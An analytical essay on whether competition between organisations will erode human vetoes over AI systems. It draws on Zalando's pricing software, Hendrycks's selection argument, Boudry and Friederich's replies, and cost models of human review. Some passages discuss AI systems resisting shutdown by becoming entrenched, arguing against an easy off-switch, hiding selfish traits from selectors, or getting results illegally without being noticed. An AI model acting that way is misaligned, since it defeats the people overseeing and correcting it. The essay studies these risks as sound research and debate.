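# Human vetoes over AI systems and competition between organisations

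## What a human veto is, and how competition could remove it

A human veto over an AI system is a person's effective power to refuse, correct or stop what the system does. Some writers on AI risk argue that organisations will lose this power even if nobody wants to give it up, because an organisation that keeps a human veto will be slower and more expensive to run than rivals without one. Others answer that the person catches mistakes that would have cost more than the delay. The disagreement is about how organisations compete, so it applies to shops as well as to armies and AI laboratories.

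Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, offers about 600,000 products at any given time (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026, *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*), and software sets most of the prices. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes the weekly routine. A forecasting model predicts how much of each product customers in each country would buy at 15 possible discount levels. An optimiser then picks the discount, between 0% and 70%, that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each follow one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, see the software's price and may replace it with a lower one. If they do nothing, the software's price stands. During the study period, the managers' prices made up about 7% of daily price observations and brought in about 15% of revenue.

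Each such replacement is an override, a single use of the veto. Managers sometimes have good reason to override the software, since they may have noticed a trend that does not yet show in the sales data. But they choose one discount for every country, though demand differs between countries, and they may distrust the software without cause. A false veto is an override that blocks a decision that would have turned out well. The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately.

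Mistakes also differ in size and in whom they harm. A tail loss is a rare loss large enough to outweigh many ordinary gains. For example, a forecasting fault could mark down the whole winter range by 70% in every country a week before the cold arrives. Zalando caps both the discount and the week-on-week price change, partly to prevent such accidents. An external cost is harm that falls on people outside the organisation that made the decision. Pricing software can cause this kind of harm by keeping prices high. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites studies of fuel retailing, e-commerce and rental housing in which algorithmic pricing can raise prices or markups, so that customers pay more and the seller earns more. A manager who vetoed such a price would cost the firm money. Competition therefore gives a firm some reason to keep a veto that prevents tail losses, but much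 less reason to keep one that only protects outsiders.

### Approval, interruption and shutdown

The word "veto" covers at least three arrangements, and they have very different prices.

With approval, nothing happens until a person agrees. Zara, another fashion retailer, ran clearance sales this way. An algorithm recommended markdowns, and managers adopted or overrode them (IESE Business School, 2023). With interruption, the system acts by default and a person watching may step in, as Zalando's category managers do. With shutdown or correction, a person switches off the whole system, restricts its use or changes its aims.

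Different people can hold these powers over one machine. In a hospital example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist overrides a single wrong reading, a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it. Correction of the whole system can also be quite undramatic. In the tool that Zalando built for sales events, the software picks each discount *d* to maximise

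LTP(*d*) + α · NMV(*d*),

where LTP is long-term profit, NMV is roughly the value of sales after returns and tax, and α is a number that people choose. A higher α gives up more future profit for sales now. Someone who changes α changes prices across the whole assortment without having looked at any of them.

Regulators and engineers usually describe these arrangements by where the person stands relative to a "loop". A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and can step in, and a person over the loop, or in command, sets objectives and reviews results. These categories match the three forms of veto only loosely, but being in the loop is sharply distinct from being on it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) separates the two by whether the person is a causally necessary part of every decision or can intervene without taking part in every one.

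When a person must approve every decision, each approval takes time. If managers at Zalando spent one minute approving the price of each of 600,000 products, a single round would take 10,000 hours, or a full forty-hour week for 250 people. Approving separate prices for each country would take longer. According to Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Commission's expert group on AI wrote in its 2019 guidelines that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor necessarily desirable.

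Letting people interrupt an AI system costs a firm less than having them approve every decision. The firm still pays people to watch and bears the losses from their mistaken vetoes, but decisions that nobody questions go ahead at full speed. The difficulty is then knowing when to step in. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the watcher needs a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one.

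Being able to shut a system down places little burden on a firm until someone does it, though the firm must keep another way of doing the work. When the system is shut down, the firm loses everything it was producing. Shutdown also tends to come late, because a person who reviews only aggregate results learns of individual harms after they have happened.

Organisations can mix the three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends doing so according to the stakes, reserving approval for decisions above some value or for vulnerable people. Zalando's sales-event tool reduces the effort of approval in another way, by having people choose between complete sets of discounts for an assortment. The tool cut the time for a pricing decision from hours to minutes, and Birr and colleagues write that the firm kept people in charge for financial accountability. But because one approval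 covers many prices, the person approving knows little about any one of them.

If competition does remove vetoes, we would expect it to remove approval first and shutdown last. Even if competition leads a company to stop having a manager approve every price, the company may still keep someone who can turn the software off.

### Vetoes that exist only on paper

A firm under pressure can save the cost of a veto without abolishing it, by keeping the reviewer's job title but reducing the job. The veto is then nominal, meaning that it exists in rules or job titles but is almost never used, or cannot be used with understanding. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight" and lists what the reviewer may lack: time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives a similar test, taken from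 earlier work, with four conditions for an effective overseer. The person must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, have control over themselves (not be exhausted or drunk, for instance) and want to do the job properly.

Saving money can damage every one of these. Fewer reviewers means tired reviewers, and a bonus for throughput changes what they want.

A high volume of decisions can make review superficial even where no AI is under review. When Zalando's category managers propose overrides, pricing managers in each country must approve them, in batches that can contain thousands of products. The pricing managers check whether the overall discount level suits the country's business constraints, but they don't check individual prices. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it doesn't provide a second human check on each price.

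Counting overrides is an obvious but imperfect way to look for a veto that exists only in name. People have little reason to override software that is nearly always right, and a firm hopes never to use a shutdown at all. So we also need to ask whether the institution keeps a real capacity to slow, challenge and, when necessary, stop the system, which is how *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* frames the question.

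### How selection works on organisations

The claim that vetoes will disappear "even if nobody wants it" relies on evolution by selection, a theory from biology that also applies outside it. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in whatever produced the difference. While all three hold, the population changes. Inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic, and selection does not require scarcity. For example, two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster.

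The same holds for firms in a growing market. For illustration, suppose retailers that keep a veto grow by 5% a year, retailers without one grow by 8%, and each group starts with half of the market. After 25 years the first group has a third of the market, and after 50 years a fifth, even though all its firms have survived and grown every year. Selection pressure is the tendency of a trait, here the veto, to become more or less common because it affects how well those that have it survive, grow or are copied.

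The example also shows that the process can be slow. Lewontin cites evening primroses in which one type of pollen outdoes another by 2.7 to 1, so the losing gene becomes ten times rarer in about 2.3 generations. At the example's invented growth rates, a tenfold fall relative to rivals takes about 82 years. A real selection pressure may therefore not matter, because the technology and the law will have changed long before it has its full effect.

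*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) identifies economic counterparts to these conditions. Imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. The pressure on a veto can arise in several ways.

Bankruptcy is the most familiar way competition could remove a veto, since firms that make losses disappear. But a firm needs only some profit against its actual competitors to survive, so a retailer with an expensive veto is safe as long as its rivals are no better. In the arithmetic above, competition works through faster growth instead, which doesn't require any firm to fail.

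Imitation is probably quicker than either, since a retailer can copy a rival's pricing system without waiting for any company to fail. But managers copy what they can see, such as a competitor changing its prices every day, and they cannot see a rare, large loss that has not happened yet. A practice can therefore spread through a whole industry before the loss that would have been evidence against it occurs.

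Investors and customers can also put pressure on a firm. Birr and colleagues mention that Zalando, as a publicly traded company, commits to specific business objectives, and that its pricing teams have to intervene more often during sales because of pressure from other retailers. Outside pressure may also favour the veto, since a lender who fears a rare but very large loss, or a customer who wants a person to answer for errors, would have reason to prefer a firm that kept it.

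Competition could remove human vetoes without anyone deciding against human control. Alchian imagines an economist who asks businessmen how they respond to higher wages, and every one says he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour would still have lower costs and better odds of survival, so the average firm would end up using less labour. The pessimists' mechanism is the same, with vetoes in place of labour. Every executive could say sincerely that a person will always have the last word, and the average firm could still end up using vetoes less, provided that a veto costs more than it saves. "Formal models of when a veto pays" covers how to calculate whether it does.

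Alchian also warns against explaining success by looking only at the winners. In a thought experiment he borrows from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, by luck alone. A firm's success over decades, with or without a veto, is therefore weak evidence about the veto's effect unless we know how many similar firms began.

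### Selection among organisations and among AI systems

Organisations compete with each other, and AI systems compete with each other for adoption. These two populations are easy to confuse. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Lewontin's conditions to the population of AI systems.

Zalando went through a change of the second kind. Its regular forecasting model, a large neural network that made weekly forecasts, was too coarse and too expensive for sales events, so staff brought in a different kind of model that makes daily forecasts for those events. One system took over part of another's work while the firm carried on, and people made the choice. Their power to choose and discard systems is itself a form of veto. Selection among AI systems can therefore happen with complete human control or without any human control.

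The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes interactors from replicators. An interactor meets its environment as a whole and does well or badly there, and a replicator is what gets copied as a result. When retailers compete, the interactor is the firm and the replicator is a practice, such as letting managers override prices.

The two levels can also work in opposite directions. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that multiplies faster than the normal particle inside a cell, and kills the organism once it has taken over completely. An AI system might likewise spread through a company because its recommendations are pleasant to accept, and leave the company worse off. Competition between companies would then work against the system and favour whoever could have refused it.

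### Three possible outcomes

In the first outcome, people keep their veto and continue to refuse some of what their AI systems propose. The organisations that let them do so are not outcompeted, because the refusals prevent more losses than they cause or because something outside the market protects these organisations.

In the second case, the veto remains in name only. Zalando would still employ category managers, and its annual report could still mention human oversight, but the managers would approve whatever the AI system recommended.

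In the third outcome, organisations with a human veto lose their customers to rivals without one, and the veto disappears when those organisations do. The most extreme such rival is a fully automated organisation, in which AI systems make all the operating and strategic decisions, whoever owns it. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that could run one, making the decisions now reserved for chief executives, with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A company whose human shareholders only collected dividends would qualify, but Zalando would not if people still decided which countries to sell in, even if software set every price. Some firms might see the third outcome coming and abolish their own vetoes to avoid it, in which case the firms would survive but people would still lose control.

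The outcome may differ between industries and between types of veto. In retail, human approval could become nominal while people keep the power to shut systems down, and a hospital could keep both vetoes. A working veto and a nominal one look identical from a distance because the job titles and policies are the same. Telling them apart requires records of what people refused and whether they were right to refuse it.

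## The evolutionary argument and the objections to it

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues not only that humans will lose their vetoes but also that the most influential AI systems will be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread copies of themselves at the expense of others. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending anything, just as the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no plan when it drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it.

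The part of his argument that bears on human control has six premises:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New AI systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate what already exists.
3. Some AI systems spread more than others, partly because of how they differ.
4. Competition makes companies and armed forces hand more and more decisions to AI systems.
5. Overseers check the output carefully at first, but stop after months or years in which nothing needed correcting.
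6. Systems that are hard to switch off outlast systems that are easy to switch off.

If all six premises are true, organisations stop vetoing individual AI decisions because nobody checks them, and they cannot shut a system down because they have come to depend on it. Hendrycks presents much of this, including the dropped checks, as a story he calls hypothetical and speculative. The story describes how people could lose control, and how likely that is depends on how strong each premise is.

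### Variation, inheritance and success

The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions for evolution by selection, applied to AI systems, and even the critics accept them. Developers sell many different systems, and customers adopt some and ignore others. Each new version takes something from earlier ones, even when a company trains a model from scratch, since it reuses the designs and datasets that worked before.

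Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average level of a trait changes in a population. If new systems inherit the trait unchanged, the formula is

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄,

where *z* is a system's level of the trait, *w* is the number of copies (itself included) that the system leaves in the next period, and w̄ is the average of *w*. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The formula contains nothing about why some systems leave more copies, so it applies equally to a virus spreading through unprotected computers and to software that a purchasing manager picks from a catalogue.

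If the conditions are met, we can therefore conclude that there is some selection, but not how strong it is or in which direction it acts. Hendrycks says the pressure will be intense if systems adapt quickly, if many varied systems exist, or if economic or international competition is fierce. He also describes a case, which he thinks highly improbable, where there is hardly any pressure because a laboratory called OpenMind sells its algorithm at such a reasonable price that others have little incentive to build their own.

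He expects AI systems to evolve far faster than animals, because several generations of software could pass within minutes. But that speed requires systems that copy and modify themselves without waiting for approval. People would already have lost the veto by then, so the speed can't explain how they lost it.

### Natural selection or breeding

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use the example of dogs to argue that AI systems can evolve without becoming selfish. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, but people decide which dogs breed. Owners put down a dog that attacks people, or at least do not breed from it, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. We should expect selfishness from blind selection, where nobody chooses the survivors, but when people choose, the result depends on what they want.

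The philosophers Boudry and Friederich rely on a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian population, offspring inherit only from their parents, most changes are small, and nobody directs the process. By contrast, AI companies borrow ideas from competitors, sometimes redesign a system from the ground up, and deliberately choose what to release. Boudry and Friederich think this last difference matters most.

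Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. In the philosophers' view, AI systems are still very much domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other language models in the wild.

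Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. In their reading, he uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes dog breeding, to show that AI systems evolve. He then relies on what blind selection does in the wild to predict that these systems will be selfish.

In an appendix written before their article, Hendrycks explained why he does not separate natural from artificial selection. He argues that people who appear to be in charge often have little choice, because they must stay competitive. If one laboratory removes a dangerous but useful trait, its system becomes less competitive, and another laboratory can sell a version that keeps the trait. People may also intervene too late, once a system is on the market and others depend on it. He concludes that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural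 selection.

This is a good reply, but it shows that the breeder isn't free without showing which traits competition forces the breeder to choose. A kennel whose customers all want gentle dogs also faces competition, and it will end up with gentle dogs. So we need to know which traits the buyers of AI systems reward.

In *The Selfish Machine*, his summary of the article, Boudry (2025) answers that buyers mostly reward friendliness. Companies rush to correct a chatbot that encourages suicide, and some chatbots have become so cautious that customers complain they are boring. He extends the point to armed forces, since a government may want a robot that kills, but no government wants one that turns on its makers. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't make a system safe for everyone else, since people also breed fighting dogs.

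Buyers can only reward what they see, which weakens this answer. Hendrycks distinguishes being useful from appearing useful, and both help a product to spread. If an AI system gets good results by illegal means and nobody notices, its owner will consider it a success and buy more like it. Dog breeders have an easier job because bites are easy to notice.

An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfish traits on purpose. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. They do not rule out other catastrophes involving deceptive AI, but those would need a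 different argument.

The analogy with dogs is less reassuring about vetoes than about selfishness. Dogs stay tame because people control which dogs breed, and the corresponding control over AI systems is the power to refuse, correct or withdraw them. Boudry and Friederich therefore assume that people keep a veto, which is the point in question. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral", that is, copied themselves and competed for resources without supervision.

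If people succeed in selecting AI systems for obedience, vetoes may even disappear faster, because people may be more willing to let obedient systems decide everything. A manager has much less reason to watch a pricing system that has behaved perfectly for three years than one that keeps trying to get around its limits.

### Whether competition forces organisations to delegate

Hendrycks compares a company that insists on human labour to a clothing company that insists on manual looms. He expects companies to delegate more to AI systems in small steps. For example, a company whose AI system has spent a year writing successful advertisements from detailed instructions may find it more efficient to ask for a whole new campaign based on past successes. The company gives up control over advertising as its instructions become shorter, without anyone deciding to do so.

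He also points out that microprocessors operate at least a million times faster than neurons. If AI systems thought a million times faster than people, waiting one second for a human would be like a person waiting 11 days. But this compares components, and gives little evidence of how much a delay costs a business. For example, a supplier that takes a week to deliver a machine will take that long whether a person or a program places the order.

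A related thesis, known as gradual disempowerment, needs neither selfish AI systems nor a sudden jump in their abilities. It holds that firms with strict human oversight would be at a significant competitive disadvantage, so people would lose influence bit by bit. Losses in one area would then make losses in others more likely. For example, firms that grew rich by removing oversight could use their money to campaign against laws requiring it, and it might become impossible to reverse the process. (Whether the owners of such firms would at least keep control for themselves is a separate dispute, covered in "Companies run by AI without human managers".)

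There is a simple mathematical reason to think that a veto puts a company at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies instruct their AI systems to make the company as large as possible, and the second adds the condition that its managers must stay in charge. Adding a condition to a maximisation problem can lower the maximum but never raise it. So the first company should do at least as well as the second, provided that its AI system finds the best plan and carries it out.

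That is a large proviso, and the main business objection to the premise targets it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that poorly controlled AI is too error-prone to make business sense. If an AI system makes expensive mistakes, managers can use their veto to correct a bad plan, and the company that keeps the veto may grow faster. Robotaxi firms, for example, can lose a permit after one bad crash. Hendrycks could accept this for today's systems, since he predicts delegation to systems that are more reliable than people. The two sides may therefore disagree more about how long AI systems will remain error-prone than about how businesses behave.

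Even where a veto does cost a firm something, the effect on its market share depends on whether the cost recurs. Suppose two groups of firms each have half of a market, and keeping a veto shrinks one group by a tenth, once. If both then grow at the same rate, that group's share falls to about 47% and stays there. If the veto instead reduces its growth from 8% to 7% every year, its share is about 39% after 50 years and still falling. Developing a reliable way to shut a system down resembles the one-off cost, while reviewers' salaries must be paid every year. The claim that competition removes vetoes altogether depends on the cost recurring.

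Boudry and Friederich cite two industries in which competition did not erode safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, although critics had predicted that competition between operators would lower standards.

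These examples show that competition and safety can go together, but for different reasons. Airline passengers choose the airline and would die in a crash, so they have a strong reason to pay for safety. People who live near a nuclear reactor don't choose it in the same way. Boudry attributes the safety of nuclear power mainly to public fear of radiation, and thinks the resulting regulation is now excessive. On his account, political pressure did more than customers to protect the neighbours. We should expect the same when an AI system's errors harm people who never bought it.

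Safety can also improve without strengthening the human veto. An airline could make flights safer by giving pilots more power to refuse a take-off, or by installing software that takes a dangerous decision away from them. We couldn't tell from a falling accident rate which change the airline had made.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor. Nuclear engineers can analyse known failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general AI system could cause harm in ways nobody has listed. They still see no reason why AI's wide range of uses should favour selfish systems, because every use brings its own tests and requirements.

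Hendrycks cites the design of AI systems as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is stronger and can learn other games, but its reasoning is much harder to follow. Developers accepted less transparency in exchange for better performance, and he expects the trend to continue.

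Developers here gave up understanding but kept the power to refuse, since anyone can switch off a program they do not understand. However, a reviewer who cannot follow the reasons for a recommendation has something closer to a nominal veto. Boudry and Friederich answer that people bred animals and crops for centuries without knowing about DNA, and could still select for the traits they wanted. They add that this ignorance had drawbacks, since breeders sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes.

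A person may be worth keeping just because people think differently from machines. Groups with varied members often decide better than any one member, and Hendrycks accepts that this may favour including people at first. Once AI systems surpass people in every cognitive respect, he expects all-AI groups to do better, and he compares a mixed group to a jury of adults and toddlers. I think the comparison is too quick, because a second judge contributes more than accuracy. If a reviewer's mistakes are unlike the system's, a disagreement between them marks a case worth checking again, even if the reviewer is usually the one who is wrong.

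### Whether people stop checking

If reviewers make no corrections for a long time, the AI system may be making no mistakes, or automation bias may be keeping the reviewers from noticing them. The premise doesn't depend on which explanation is true, because in either case a manager looking for savings sees a team that hasn't changed anything for two years.

The savings may be sensible if the possible mistakes are small, but they are much harder to justify if there is a risk of a rare but very large loss. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 120 chance each month of causing a disaster, or one every ten years on average. The probability of two years without a disaster is (119/120)²⁴, or about 82%, so about four in five companies using this system would have no disaster in that time and could conclude that their checks were a waste of money.

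An essay in the newsletter Understanding AI argues instead that competition is unlikely to force companies to abandon human review altogether, and that decision-makers are unlikely to accept that a proposal is too sophisticated for them to understand because a superhuman AI wrote it. One reader replied that people defer to experts all the time.

Both could be right, because the essay's claim is about abandoning review altogether. An executive who defers to an AI system as she would to a specialist may still hold a meeting, ask a few questions and sign the proposal. Review then continues, but the veto becomes nominal. Refuting the premise in a form that matters for human control requires showing that companies keep reviewing proposals and that the reviewers are willing and able to reject them.

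A company can also check only a sample. At Zalando, reviewing a random 1% of the prices would take 100 hours instead of the 10,000 needed for a full round. This would quickly expose a fault that affected one price in a hundred, but it would be much less useful against rare faults. If six prices in the whole range were wrong, the sample would have only about a 6% chance of including any of them. Sampling could therefore allow companies in competitive markets to keep human review, but it would leave most of the tail risk in place.

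### The system that is easy to switch off

Hendrycks asks us to imagine two AI systems. One is easy to deactivate, while the other is so tightly integrated into daily operations that deactivating it is inconvenient or difficult. People are much more likely to switch off the first, so the second survives.

Suppose retailers run 100 copies of a system that is easy to switch off and 100 of one that is difficult, and in a year they switch off 40 of the easy systems and 10 of the difficult ones. That leaves 60 easy systems and 90 difficult ones, so the difficult share rises from 50% to 60%. The Price equation gives the same answer. If *z* is 1 for a difficult system and 0 for an easy one, the covariance of *w* and *z* is 0.075 and the average of *w* is 0.75, and dividing the first by the second gives the rise of 0.1. After five years at these rates, about 8 easy systems and 59 difficult ones remain,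 so 88% of the survivors are hard to switch off, even though no system has resisted being switched off.

But the example only counts survival, and systems also spread when people install new ones. Suppose buyers dislike being trapped, so that for every 10 easy systems that survive the year, retailers install another 6, while nobody installs new difficult ones. There would then be 96 easy systems and 90 difficult ones, and the easy kind would be gaining. Whether the premise holds depends on buyers as well as on the people who can switch the systems off.

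Buyers may not get a clear choice. Hendrycks suggests that an AI system could argue that an easy off-switch makes it less reliable, or could make its operators depend on it for their basic needs. Operators can also become dependent without any encouragement from the system. If a retailer lets go of the staff who used to set prices, it still has a formal veto over its pricing software, but switching the software off would leave nobody to set prices.

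Boudry thinks that developers should aim for AI systems that have no instinct for self-preservation and never resist being switched off or reprogrammed. He notes that breeding has not achieved this in animals. Cattle are far more docile than their wild ancestors, but they still kick when in distress, because breeders had to start from creatures that natural selection had already shaped. AI developers may have an easier starting point. But removing the instinct would not help the retailer with no pricing staff, because the obstacle there is the retailer's dependence on its AI system.

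Hendrycks's paper also contains what looks like a counterexample, in a passage about something else. Microsoft prevented users from removing its browser, Internet Explorer, and some websites required it, but people still abandoned it as it became slow and incompatible with newer sites. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022.

Users could leave the browser installed and open another one, which might not be possible with a more deeply embedded system. Hendrycks's comparison with the internet is better. It is too late to shut the internet down and design a more secure replacement, because everybody would have to agree to do it together. The premise is most plausible for systems like this, which many organisations use to deal with one another, and least plausible for a tool that one firm can replace in a few days.

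### What would count against each premise

Part of the dispute is over whether to call a competitive market in AI systems natural selection or breeding, which is a choice of words that no observation could settle. Boudry and Friederich say the same about whether breeding counts as natural selection. The argument depends on which traits spread, and we can observe that.

The claims that AI systems vary, inherit traits from earlier systems and succeed unequally are empirical, but fairly safe. They would fail only if a single unchanging system took over the market, if new systems were built without drawing on earlier ones, or if a system's traits made no difference to its success. The strength of the selection pressure is much less certain. If developers repeatedly removed dangerous but profitable traits and kept their market share, that would be evidence that people influence which traits persist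 more than competition does.

To test the claim about delegation, we would compare firms that kept human approval with firms in the same industry that dropped it. The comparison would have to include firms that failed and run long enough for rare losses to occur. If the firms that kept approval grew at least as fast, without a law or a monopoly protecting them, this would count against the claim. A few good years for the automated firms would be only weak evidence for it, because many dangerous systems also do well for a few years.

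An employer could test whether reviewers are still checking the system's output by inserting known errors and counting how many they catch. If reviewers still caught most of the inserted errors after several years in which real errors were rare, and employers still paid them to check, the premise would be wrong for that kind of work.

Testing the claim about switching off requires records of comparable systems that differ in how hard they are to remove. It would count against the claim if the systems that are easier to remove became more common over time, or if buyers paid extra for them. The records would also have to show how often anyone tried to remove a system, because we can't learn whether being hard to switch off helped a system survive if nobody ever wanted to switch it off.

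## Formal models of when a veto pays

Whether competition removes a veto depends first on whether the veto costs a firm more than it saves. We can write this down for approval, where a person checks each decision before it takes effect. Suppose a decision is bad with probability *p*, the reviewer catches a share *q* of the bad ones, and each catch avoids a loss of *L*. Each review costs *c* in the reviewer's time and *d* in delay. The reviewer also blocks a share *f* of the good decisions by mistake, and each of these false vetoes forfeits a gain of *g*. On average, the veto pays when

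*qpL* > *c* + *d* + *f*(1 − *p*)*g*.

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents, and the right side is the average cost of one review.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical firm, a reviewer catches 60% of bad decisions. Each review costs $5 in the reviewer's time and $3 in delay. The reviewer also blocks 2% of good decisions, each of which would have earned $100, so false vetoes add about $2. The total cost is about $10 per review.

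| Chance that a decision is bad | Loss avoided by a catch | Average saving per review | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $30 | $10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $3 | $10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $60 | $10 |

When the AI system becomes ten times more reliable, the saving from the same reviewer falls from three times the reviewer's cost to less than a third of it. If each bad decision loses $50,000, human approval costs more than it saves once fewer than about one decision in 3,000 is bad.

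But the saving depends on *p* times *L*, so reliability alone doesn't determine whether approval is worthwhile. Approval remains worthwhile if firms give more reliable systems bigger decisions. For example, a retailer might let software choose discounts at first and the sites of new warehouses later.

Even a veto worth six times its cost, as in the last row, can look like a waste of money when bad decisions are rare. If the firm in that row makes 1,000 decisions a year, it has a 61% chance of going five years without a bad one.

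With interruption, decisions go ahead unless someone steps in, so *d* is close to zero. But *q* will usually be lower too, since some bad decisions take effect before anyone notices. The answer also depends on how good reviewers are, which "Field experiments on overrides inside firms" covers.

### Losses that fall on other people

A firm has a financial reason to count only its own share of *L*. If the firm in the first row bears $10,000 of the $50,000 loss and its customers or neighbours bear the rest, one review saves the firm $6 on average and costs it $10, so the firm drops the veto. The review still saves society as a whole $30 on average. In this example, the firm keeps the veto only if it bears at least a third of the harm.

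Bankruptcy has a similar effect. A firm with $100,000 of assets cannot lose more than that, so creditors and victims bear the rest of a $1 million loss. In the last row, a review therefore saves the firm's owners $6 instead of $60.

Making firms pay for the harm they cause can fix this, but only if it changes what they do. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, modelled whether the developer or the operator of an AI system should be liable when its false output causes harm. They found that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. In the example, full liability leads the firm to restore the veto when one decision in 1,000 is bad. When one in 10,000 is bad, the firm would rather pay for the occasional $50,000 loss, and reviewing every decision wouldn't benefit society either.

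False vetoes can harm outsiders too. If a bank's reviewer wrongly refuses a mortgage, the bank loses some interest income, but the applicant may lose the house they wanted to buy. A bank that ignores this harm may keep a veto that society would be better off without.

### Reviewing only the riskiest decisions

Firms can review only the decisions most likely to be bad. Suppose that one decision in 10,000 is bad, as in the second row, and that a risk score flags 5% of decisions, including 60% of the bad ones. About one in 830 flagged decisions is bad, so reviewing a flagged decision saves $36 on average, while the review costs $10.

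Reviewing 10,000 decisions costs $100,000 and prevents $30,000 of losses. Reviewing only the 500 with the highest risk scores costs $5,000 and prevents $18,000. A less accurate score would also be enough, because review saves money as long as the selected decisions are more than about 3.3 times as risky as the average.

The drawback is that 40% of the bad decisions now go through without a human check because the score rated them as safe. If the score comes from the same AI system that made the decision, both may be wrong for the same reason.

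### Paying reviewers to stay alert

The example has assumed that the reviewer always catches 60% of bad decisions. *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, studies reviewers who choose how hard to look. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they found that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A firm might respond by delaying the better AI, or by dropping review and accepting occasional failures. It might even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

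Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the reviewer can submit the AI system's answer without checking it, and the firm sees only whether the final answer was right.

Suppose the reviewer in the worked example either checks properly or doesn't check at all. Checking costs the reviewer $5 and raises the chance of a right answer by *qp*, which is 0.06 percentage points when one decision in 1,000 is bad. If the firm pays a bonus for right answers, the bonus must be at least $5 / 0.0006, or about $8,300, to make checking worthwhile. The reviewer would collect it for nearly every decision, checked or not. When one decision in 10,000 is bad, the minimum bonus rises to about $83,000.

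Yin and colleagues proved that if pay is a linear function of the number of right answers, average pay must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*. The minimum they established for more sophisticated rules based on the same information grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p* for a risk-neutral reviewer, but it still has no upper limit.

No firm would pay $8,300 for a review that saves $30. If a firm pays an ordinary wage instead, reviewers have no financial reason to check anything, and the veto becomes nominal even if they are capable and nobody has cut their number.

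As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for correcting them. If 2% of decisions contain a planted error, a bonus of about $420 per correction makes checking worth $5 to the reviewer, however rare the AI system's own mistakes are. The bonuses cost the firm an average of only $5 per decision. The planted errors must look like real ones, so the firm can alter the system's answers in realistic ways or reuse old mistakes that people have already corrected.

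Planted errors keep the reviewer alert, but they do not raise the cost of real errors. If one decision in 10,000 is bad and each catch saves $50,000, an alert reviewer who catches 60% of bad decisions still saves only $3 per decision reviewed, while each review costs $10.

The result about pay assumes that pay depends only on whether final answers are right and never falls below zero, so it does not cover a bounty for each real error caught. When one decision in 1,000 is bad, a bounty of $8,300 would cost only about $5 per decision on average. But the reviewer would wait about 1,700 decisions between payments, and would be tempted to challenge good decisions in the hope of being paid.

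Yin and colleagues also assume that reviewers know exactly how often the AI system is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) drops this assumption and studies workers who misjudge what the AI can do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an AI system wears down the abilities that oversight requires, so even a well-paid reviewer might get worse with time. These models of pay concern a contract between an employer and its workers, so we cannot infer from them how fast competitors would overtake a firm that kept paying for review.

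### From cost to selection speed

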